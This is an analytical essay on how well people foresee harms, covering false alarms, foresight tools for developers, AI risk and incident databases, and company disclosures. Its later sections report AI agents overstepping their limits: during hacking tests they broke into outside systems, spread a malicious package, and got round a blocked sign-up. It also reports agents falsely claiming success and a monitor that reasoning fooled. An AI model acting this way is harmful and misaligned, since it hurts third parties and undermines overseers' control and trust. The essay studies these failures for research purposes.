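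This is a good answer to the charge of false certainty, but it makes anticipation difficult to test, because events cannot contradict a scenario that its author never expected to happen. People also have to choose which of countless scenarios are likely or serious enough to be worth discussing, so they still make rough predictions. A fairer test would be whether people who explore scenarios later make better decisions than people who do not.

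### Late lessons and false alarms

Historians can check past warnings. In 2001 and 2013, the European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, on subjects including asbestos, lead in petrol and BSE ("mad cow disease"). For each case, the researchers asked when the first plausible warning appeared, where the knowledge came from, and what society did with it, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

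The agency reports that in most of the cases somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. This suggests that a lack of foresight was not the main obstacle. Robodebt was similar, in that lawyers warned the Australian government about it. But the agency chose cases in which the harm is now well established, so its selection, like the Macchiarini case, leaves out the critics who were wrong.

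The agency knew about this gap. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, looked for such examples using a definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

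Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had taken compulsory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They consulted reviews by international scientific bodies first, then national ones, then individual studies.

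Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third were real risks. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution would have created a risk of its own.

| Genuine false alarm | What US authorities did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight | Had more maize planted in 1971, fearing another ruined harvest | The blight came back but did far less damage |
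| Swine flu | Began to vaccinate the whole population in 1976 | No epidemic came |
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning on the label from 1977 | The sweetener causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently not in people |
| Food irradiation | Were slow to approve it | International reviews found irradiated food safe to eat |

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can look reasonable beforehand. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and three popular theories about the timing of flu epidemics suggested that it would return. President Ford dedicated $135 million to vaccines, and about 40 million of some 200 million Americans received one before it became clear that the epidemic was not coming. The vaccination programme led to some deaths.

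One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Collingridge would presumably have liked this plan, because the government could have abandoned it with little loss. Officials thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once people were falling ill. They had some evidence for this, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before a large outbreak began. With hindsight, storing the vaccine would have been better, but if the virus had spread as it did in 1918, the delay could have killed a great many people.

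Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their review does not support so broad a claim. They found that four of 88 complaints by critics met a strict definition, which does not tell us what share of all warnings were false. To find that share, a researcher would have to list all the warnings people gave in, say, 1970, including forgotten ones, and follow each one.

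The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts as a false alarm only if there is strong evidence that the risk did not exist, so undecided cases are not counted. If half of the undecided cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, the total would rise from four to about nineteen. The definition also excludes real but tiny risks that officials regulate at enormous expense, although critics also complain about over-regulation of minor risks.

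Some false alarms do harm without leading to any regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism, but large studies later failed to find a link. Hansen and Tickner class the case as an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But the alarm caused vaccination rates in the United Kingdom to fall, so an assessment of the harm done by false warnings has to include it, even if it isn't evidence of bad regulation.

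Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also suggest that companies sometimes deliberately encourage claims of over-regulation by recruiting scientists and politicians to cast doubt on evidence against their products. That could explain why the critics' list contained so many real risks.

One of the 88 cases shows how regulators can act on a warning while losing little if it proves false. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often deadly form of food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to hinder the reaction. Within a year after monitoring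 began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds. If the warning had proved false, the main loss would have been the cost of changing the recipe and carrying out some inspections.

Researchers can also compare a numerical forecast with what happened, but only if the forecast is precise enough. Hansen and Tickner cite the Rasmussen report, a 1975 study of safety at American nuclear power stations. By their account, it put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. In a country with 70 reactors, that means between one accident every three and a half years and one every 357 years. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the report, which fits the pessimistic end of the range but doesn't refute the optimistic end, since a rare accident can happen early. The range was too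 wide to be of much use, and Hansen and Tickner add that the estimates left out human error.

### Tools for researchers and developers

Researchers can avoid the problems of hindsight by running an experiment in which they give people a tool for thinking about consequences and see what it changes. Computer scientists are an obvious audience for software of this kind, since none of the 20 whom Do and colleagues interviewed used the existing brainstorming tools.

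Two of the interviewers then helped to build *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024), a searchable catalogue of the bad effects of digital technology. The team used a language model to find and summarise relevant articles from technology magazines. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) works inside the program in which a developer writes instructions for a language model. It displays news of related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, the people each use might affect, and how it might harm them. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches descriptions of new AI products with past incidents from a database of 2,034, and adds scenarios and suggestions for reducing the risk.

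| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 9 computer scientists | The same people's memory, then a web search, always in that order | Distinct undesirable consequences listed | 6.11 from memory, 3.88 more from the search, 7.00 more with BLIP |
| Farsight | 42 people at Google who build applications with language models, assigned at random | An existing written guide to harms | Change in the number of harms people listed without help, before and after using a tool | Up 2.42 with Farsight, up 3.00 with a simpler version, down 0.14 with the guide |
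| RiskLens | 21 people familiar with AI | None | People's ratings of their own plans for assessing risk, before and after | Higher on all 11 qualities |

Farsight has the strongest evidence, because Wang and colleagues assigned people at random and tested what they could do after they stopped using the tool. Participants first listed harms from a program that shortens emails, then used one of the tools on a different task, then listed harms from a program that summarises articles. In a separate comparison, 28 of them used two tools in turn and listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. That result is less impressive because the count included harms that the software had written and the participants had only selected.

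The written guide may also have been a weak comparison. Wang and colleagues suspect that it tired participants, which would explain why three of them listed fewer harms after reading it. They also tested people immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

The quality of the suggested harms is even less certain. Seven raters scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, and their scores did not differ significantly between the tools. But the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored its likelihood as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, a real difference in quality could easily have gone unnoticed. Four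 of the seven raters also co-wrote the study, though none of the raters could see which tool a harm came from.

Participants in the BLIP study opened the tool in the third round, after they had used up the answers they could remember or find online, so seven more consequences is a large gain. But everyone used BLIP in that round, so the study doesn't establish how many of the seven they would have found with another good source or more time. They could also take consequences straight from the catalogue, which makes a longer list almost inevitable. BLIP did make the lists more varied. One specialist in social media and mental health wrote mainly about health at first, and moved on to privacy, the economy and free speech only after opening BLIP.

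The RiskLens results are the weakest. People who have just spent up to two hours thinking about risk will probably rate their revised plan above their first attempt, whatever software they used. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that without a comparison group they cannot attribute the improvement to the tool.

They also report that their system beat a simpler one in 86.2% of comparisons. In each comparison, GPT-4o, a language model, looked at two past incidents and chose the one more relevant to a given product. For an email marketing service, for example, it chose an incident about AI-written phishing emails over one in which a voice assistant suggested a dangerous challenge. That choice is sensible, and a human check of 50 pairs agreed with the model 86% of the time. But the comparisons did not test whether the system could predict later harms, such as someone using the marketing service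 for phishing. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the comparisons partly measured how well the system had learned GPT-4o's preferences.

### Longer lists and fewer harms

None of these studies measured whether the harms people listed later occurred, and a longer list can be a less accurate forecast. Suppose a team lists six possible harms from its product, then uses a tool and adds three more. The product goes on to cause three harms, two from the original six and one that was never listed. The tool made the list 50% longer, which would count as success by the measure in the BLIP and Farsight studies, but it didn't help the team foresee any more of the actual harms, and the share of the team's warnings that came true fell from 33% to 22%.

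Listing a possible harm also helps only if somebody acts on it. Some Farsight users thought of safeguards without prompting, such as letting people appeal when a program wrongly removes their posts. Others felt anxious because they could do little about the harms they had found. One said that people have an "empathy quota", so a tool that raises worries without offering solutions might crowd out more useful work. Wang and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff learn to ignore alarms that rarely require action.

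Pang and colleagues asked six doctoral students to use BLIP on their own projects. The students saved an average of 7.67 relevant articles in about 13 minutes, and one realised that a feature for personalising a model might need more thought. But only three expected to use BLIP in future, and two of the others doubted that thinking about social consequences was their job.

If people act on a prediction and prevent the harm, a good prediction can look like a false alarm, as with Merton's public predictions. An experimenter could avoid this problem by randomly assigning development teams to use a foresight tool or not, then counting all the harms that each group's products caused, whether or not anyone had predicted them.

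Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose one product in ten causes serious harm, and the tool would halve that rate. With 40 products in each group, about four would cause serious harm without the tool and about two with it, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the experiment would need more than 400 products in each group, and several years for the harms to appear.

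A cheaper study could at least test whether the system predicts failures. Tang and colleagues have descriptions of 9,688 products from before November 2024, and they added records of 1,688 incidents from then until June 2026. They could use the system and only the older data to forecast which kinds of failure each product would suffer, and then look for those products in the later records. Many failures never reach a database, so a missing incident would not prove a forecast wrong. But if the forecasts matched the recorded failures no better than random guesses, there would be good reason to doubt that the system helps people foresee harm.

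## AI harms that were foreseen compared with harms that occurred

The most direct way to test foresight is to write down predictions and see whether they come true. Comparing the harms people expect from AI with the harms already on record is quicker but rougher. Three research groups have made this comparison, all using a list of expected harms that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain.

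### The MIT AI Risk Repository

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected AI risks described in earlier papers and reports. By March 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 sources. They sort the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 narrower types, such as fraud and scams, or an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with people's. They also use three questions to sort the risks by cause.

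| Question | Answers, as shares of the classified risks |
|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | An AI system 42%, people 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

Scams that use cloned voices and court cases invented by chatbots both cause harm after an AI system is deployed. A human causes the first kind of harm intentionally, while the AI causes the second unintentionally.

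The answers about intention are easy to misread because Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. These definitions remove de Zwart's distinction between harms that are intended and harms that are only foreseen. The noise in Mill Lane would count as intentional, although the navigation company never wanted it.

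The percentages describe what people have written about and do not measure how often each harm happens. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, and a worry repeated in twenty reports appears twenty times. The repository is still useful for measuring coverage. The average report dealt with only eight of the 24 types of risk, and only 7% covered risks from several AI systems interacting.

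### What incident databases record

Three public databases collect reports of AI harms that have already happened. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database and to a similar collection, AIAAIC, and editors review them. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically. All three depend heavily on journalists, so they mostly contain harms that journalists find out about and consider worth reporting.

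Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use the system, and how often each use does harm. If recorded incidents double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, it may have twice as many users, or newspapers may be reporting more of the harms.

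Incident records can greatly undercount AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of the number of chatbot users, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

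They also estimated that the total number of conversations on the subject, including those in which the chatbot responded well, rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Each conversation on the subject had probably become safer, although somebody who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary ones, and Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell. But even if their totals were a hundred times too high, the database would have missed nearly all the cases.

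The databases are also more likely to record sudden harms than gradual ones. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both of which define an incident as a single event. That definition covers a fake video of a politician but not a gradual decline in students' ability to write an essay, because the decline does not happen on a particular day.

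Li and colleagues attributed 198 of the 499 incidents to malicious use and only six to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. But the researchers worked from public reports, which rarely include what a developer expected, so developers may have been surprised by many of the other incidents too.

New laws will not fill these gaps soon. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no duty to publish the reports. Laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and they don't require publication either.

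### What developers and researchers wrote down

The first comparison uses model cards, documents in which developers describe an AI model and its limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank, and 96% were exact copies of another card's section. That left 2,672 cards with risk sections of their own, about one in 170 of those collected.

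Some of the copying is harmless, and easier to excuse than leaving the template blank. Many models on the site are small modifications of a well-known one, and a developer who adapts a model to a new language may have few new risks to report.

Rao and colleagues then sorted 37,401 mentions of risk in the cards, the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the MIT domains. Developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These were also the largest groups of incidents, at 27% and 24%. Developers' mentions matched the incidents less closely in the other five domains.

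| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control over one's life | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation, which made up 15% of all incidents. In one case, scammers used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants to Canada. Malicious use as a whole made up 22% of incidents and 17% of the researchers' list, so the gap is small for researchers, but it is large for developers.

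Shares are also a poor measure of foresight, because a researcher needs to list a risk only once, however often it later occurs. Suppose a researcher lists ten risks, including fraud, and half of the next hundred incidents are frauds. Fraud makes up 10% of the list and 50% of the incidents, even though the researcher foresaw it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Rao and colleagues counted copied risk sections every time they appeared, so one popular card's risk section could be counted thousands of times in the developers' figures. Journalists may also be more likely to report a fake video than a faulty spreadsheet. Many of the incidents happened before developers wrote the cards, so the study compares what people pay attention to with what gets reported, and does not test predictions. Its best evidence of neglect is the number of cards that don't mention risk.

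A vague entry can also match an incident without being useful. One card for a video model included the warning that the model "outputs realistic faces". That might cover the Canadian fraud, but would not have helped anyone prevent it.

Developers may miss some harms because the model is only part of the cause. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 incidents involving children and linked them more often to misuse, poor oversight and the setting in which people used the system than to defects in the model. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was an ordinary one. It became serious because nobody had to check the alarm before armed police responded. A developer who tested only the detector's accuracy would not have found this problem. (Jiao and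 colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional, because the people classifying the incidents agreed only moderately.)

### What companies told investors

The second comparison uses companies' risk disclosures to investors, which, unlike model cards, have dates that allow a before-and-after test. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 9,001 incidents and the risk warnings of 328 companies into the 24 MIT types. For 1,901 incidents, they could check what a company involved disclosed before and after the incident.

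| Had the company disclosed this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned investors about. Changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income. Alphabet had not warned investors about this type of harm before the incident and did not do so in its next filing.

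The difference between these two cases is typical. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. Differences in how much each company disclosed do not fully explain the gap. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and found that companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance by chance, compared with the actual 1%.

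Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is money. A person whose car crashes because of faulty software can sue the manufacturer, so the crash is a risk to investors. Disinformation that makes a whole country's politics worse rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. If they are right, the filings show which harms companies expect to pay for rather than which harms they foresee. Alphabet's engineers might have known exactly how a change to the search engine would affect small news sites, and its lawyers could still have left that out of the filings.

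A warning is also weak evidence that a company foresaw anything. The share of incidents of a type that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harms, or their lawyers may have started listing more risks after ChatGPT drew attention to AI. Similarly, official guidance on cybersecurity in 2011 led companies to warn of attacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less closely linked to later breaches. Almost half of the valid matches in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample relied on a general sentence about the company's AI.

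The results depend on how closely a warning has to match an incident. Companies missed 50% of incidents if the warning had to be of the same type (out of 24), 42% if it only had to be in the same broad domain (out of seven), and 26% if a warning about any harm from AI counted. Any claim that people did or did not foresee a harm also depends on how specific the prediction had to be.

Disclosure also did little to make companies report what went wrong. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The study leaves out companies that did not file with the commission. One of these is OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

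### What people complained about on Reddit

For the third comparison, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for harms that experts had not listed. The researchers used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 on Reddit, a discussion website, and it identified 575,000 as being about harm from AI. The model then sorted these complaints into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. The researchers did not show it any existing list of harms, so the categories came from the posts.

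The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 types on the MIT list, partly covered eight and left out three, including concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users mostly wrote about their own lives, and concentration of power is hard to notice in daily life.

Some complaints in the Reddit posts fell outside the MIT types. Delivery drivers objected to software that set their pay unpredictably. Office workers complained that managers had ordered them to use AI tools that worked poorly, then left them to correct the results. In about 8,500 posts, users expressed grief after a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they had become attached to. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced a popular model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired the older model for good.

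The grief is an example of a harm that is obvious in hindsight. Experts had warned that people might become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and the MIT list includes this risk. It is a short step from there to predicting that those people will suffer when a company takes the chatbot away. Rogers would have called this an indirect consequence, the kind he thought hardest to anticipate. OpenAI evidently did not expect such a strong reaction, since it briefly brought the old model back.

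Rowe and colleagues compared their categories only with the names and descriptions of the 24 MIT types, not with the 1,725 risks filed under them, so some of the "overlooked" harms may be in the database under a broader heading. The study therefore shows that the headings are too general to alert a designer to these problems, but it does not show that experts had failed to think of them.

The dataset also contains less evidence of AI harm than the number of posts suggests. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had flagged were not about AI harm, and 45% of the posts in the dataset expressed ordinary frustration with a product. Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public. Some posts described fears rather than events, so the data combine harms people have suffered with harms they expect.

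Complaints about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision, grew quickly in early 2026 as companies released them. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others said agents had reported success on tasks they had not completed.

### Agents that attacked real systems

Much more serious incidents happened in 2026 while companies and a government body were testing how well AI agents could hack. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. It eventually searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

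In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer in an invented scenario. The models were told that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test and they were online. The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

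The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to see what the agents could do. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, describes 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the volunteer in charge of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

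Mythos 5's attack through the public software library can be classified using the MIT questions and Rogers's distinctions, but few of the answers are simple.

| Question | Answer | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI cause? | AI, because the model chose whom to attack | People told it to hack a target and left it online |
| Intentional? | Not for Anthropic | Breaking into the systems was part of the model's plan |
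| Before or after deployment? | Before, since Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model | The victims were real outsiders |
| Desirable? | No, for the owners of the systems | Anthropic discovered a fault in its model |
| Direct? | Yes, for those who installed the package | The break-in at the security company depended on a stolen password |
| Anticipated? | Not by Anthropic's tests | Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behaviour |

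In this case, the safety test itself exposed outsiders to harm before deployment. Only 13% of the risks in the MIT repository arise that early, and people who worry about AI mostly imagine harm from a finished product in public use.

As with the company filings, whether anyone had foreseen the incident depends on how specific a prediction has to be to count. Researchers had foreseen the general type of incident. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an AI system might do damage because its goal covered only part of what people care about. For example, a robot told to move a box across a room might knock over a vase in its way. The MIT list also includes AI systems that use deception and other dangerous abilities to pursue goals that conflict with people's.

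Anthropic had even more specific warnings, because its own reports on earlier models had described both faults that it blames for the incidents. One is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. But Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted area. The company concludes that the incidents were more severe than anything it had seen but not "a new kind of misalignment".

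AISI, by contrast, called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. The two descriptions are compatible, since a familiar fault can have a new effect.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That would probably have been easier than improving foresight. It protects outsiders from attacks over the internet, even attacks that nobody foresaw, and so resembles the choices Collingridge recommended, which stay safe when predictions are wrong. It does not help once a company releases an agent that needs the internet to do its job.

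### When a system chooses the harmful means

The snowmobile frightened reindeer because it was loud. Its makers could have measured the noise, and a herder could have tried it near a few animals. Unlike a snowmobile, an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, so its designers can't list the effects of its actions without knowing which actions it will choose.

These choices also vary. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. A single safe test therefore proves little, because a model that does something harmful in 30% of attempts will still behave well three times in a row about a third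 of the time.

The harm in these cases also differed from the broken vase. The robot breaks the vase because the vase is in its way, and breaking it does not help the robot reach its goal. Mythos 5 needed other people's systems to continue, so the break-ins were a means to its goal. Designers can often deal with a side effect by penalizing it or moving the vase. When harm is a means, blocking one route may lead the system to look for another. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, and when it could not get one in the usual way, it found a free service that the library had not blocked.

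Merton's problem of establishing intentions also arises here, even though a model's written reasoning seems to record what the actor expected at the time, which historians of innovation rarely have. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it admitted that it should not have relied on what the model said it believed. When the researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's account of itself did not fit its behaviour, much like that of Merton's rider, who claimed to have dismounted.

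AISI initially left the same question open about its own test. In a passage that Willison quotes from its technical report, it said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up that AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. In Anthropic's case, at least, ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because clearer evidence made little difference until it was unambiguous. The pattern looks more like Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest", in which eagerness for a result crowds out attention to its other effects, though nobody knows whether the model has anything like eagerness.

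A model's reasoning can also mislead safeguards. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Other safeguards, including one that blocks dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

The testers lacked the older kind of foresight, because they knew that they had asked for an attack on a target but did not foresee which systems the model would attack or how. This holds even though the word "chooses" may give the machine too much credit. People built these models, trained them, told them to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and connected them to the internet, so the blame belongs to the people and organisations involved. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks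 the model to attack anything.

### Harms that leave no incident

In Rao and colleagues' data, which run to January 2025, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for under 1% of recorded incidents. Anyone who set priorities by that figure would have ignored the type of failure that embarrassed several leading laboratories eighteen months later. The figure was correct, but it described systems that could do much less without supervision than those of 2026.

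Incident records help even less with harms that have never happened. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster in which people lose control of an AI system, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would be likely under either estimate, with a probability of 82% under the first and 99% under the second. An observer who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right should, after those ten years, give the first a 45% chance of being right, down from 50%. If the systems also become more capable every year, the years without a disaster are even weaker evidence about the next one.

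Slow harms may be doing damage that goes unrecorded. Social, economic and environmental risks made up 18% of the researchers' list and 4% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues call the researchers "forward-thinking", because such harms take time to appear and rarely make the news. They may be right, but the numbers would be the same if the researchers were exaggerating, because neither a harm that builds up unrecorded nor one that doesn't exist would appear in a database of single events.

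Databases sometimes record a slow harm because it ends in a sudden one. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who formed an attachment to a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to be alarming. If the boy had only become lonelier, no database would have included him, nor would it include the many other users who may have become lonelier in the same way.

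To measure harms of this kind, researchers must repeatedly ask the same questions of a whole population, including people who do not use AI. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and companies' own data to study harms that are too private or too widespread for incident reports to capture. A school system could test pupils' writing every year and compare classes that adopted chatbots at different times. This would be close to the before-and-after study that Rogers wanted for villages.

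Waiting for an unprecedented disaster is not an acceptable way to test a forecast of it, but forecasters can say in advance which smaller failures they expect to see first, and how often. Tests with a known number of attempts help with this. AISI's 19 cases in 122 attempts can be compared with next year's results, whereas a count of news stories does not show how many attempts there were. People who fear losing control of AI could cite the 2026 incidents as the sort of early failure they expected, although they usually also expect systems to hide what they are doing and pursue their own aims, and Anthropic found neither in its four incidents.
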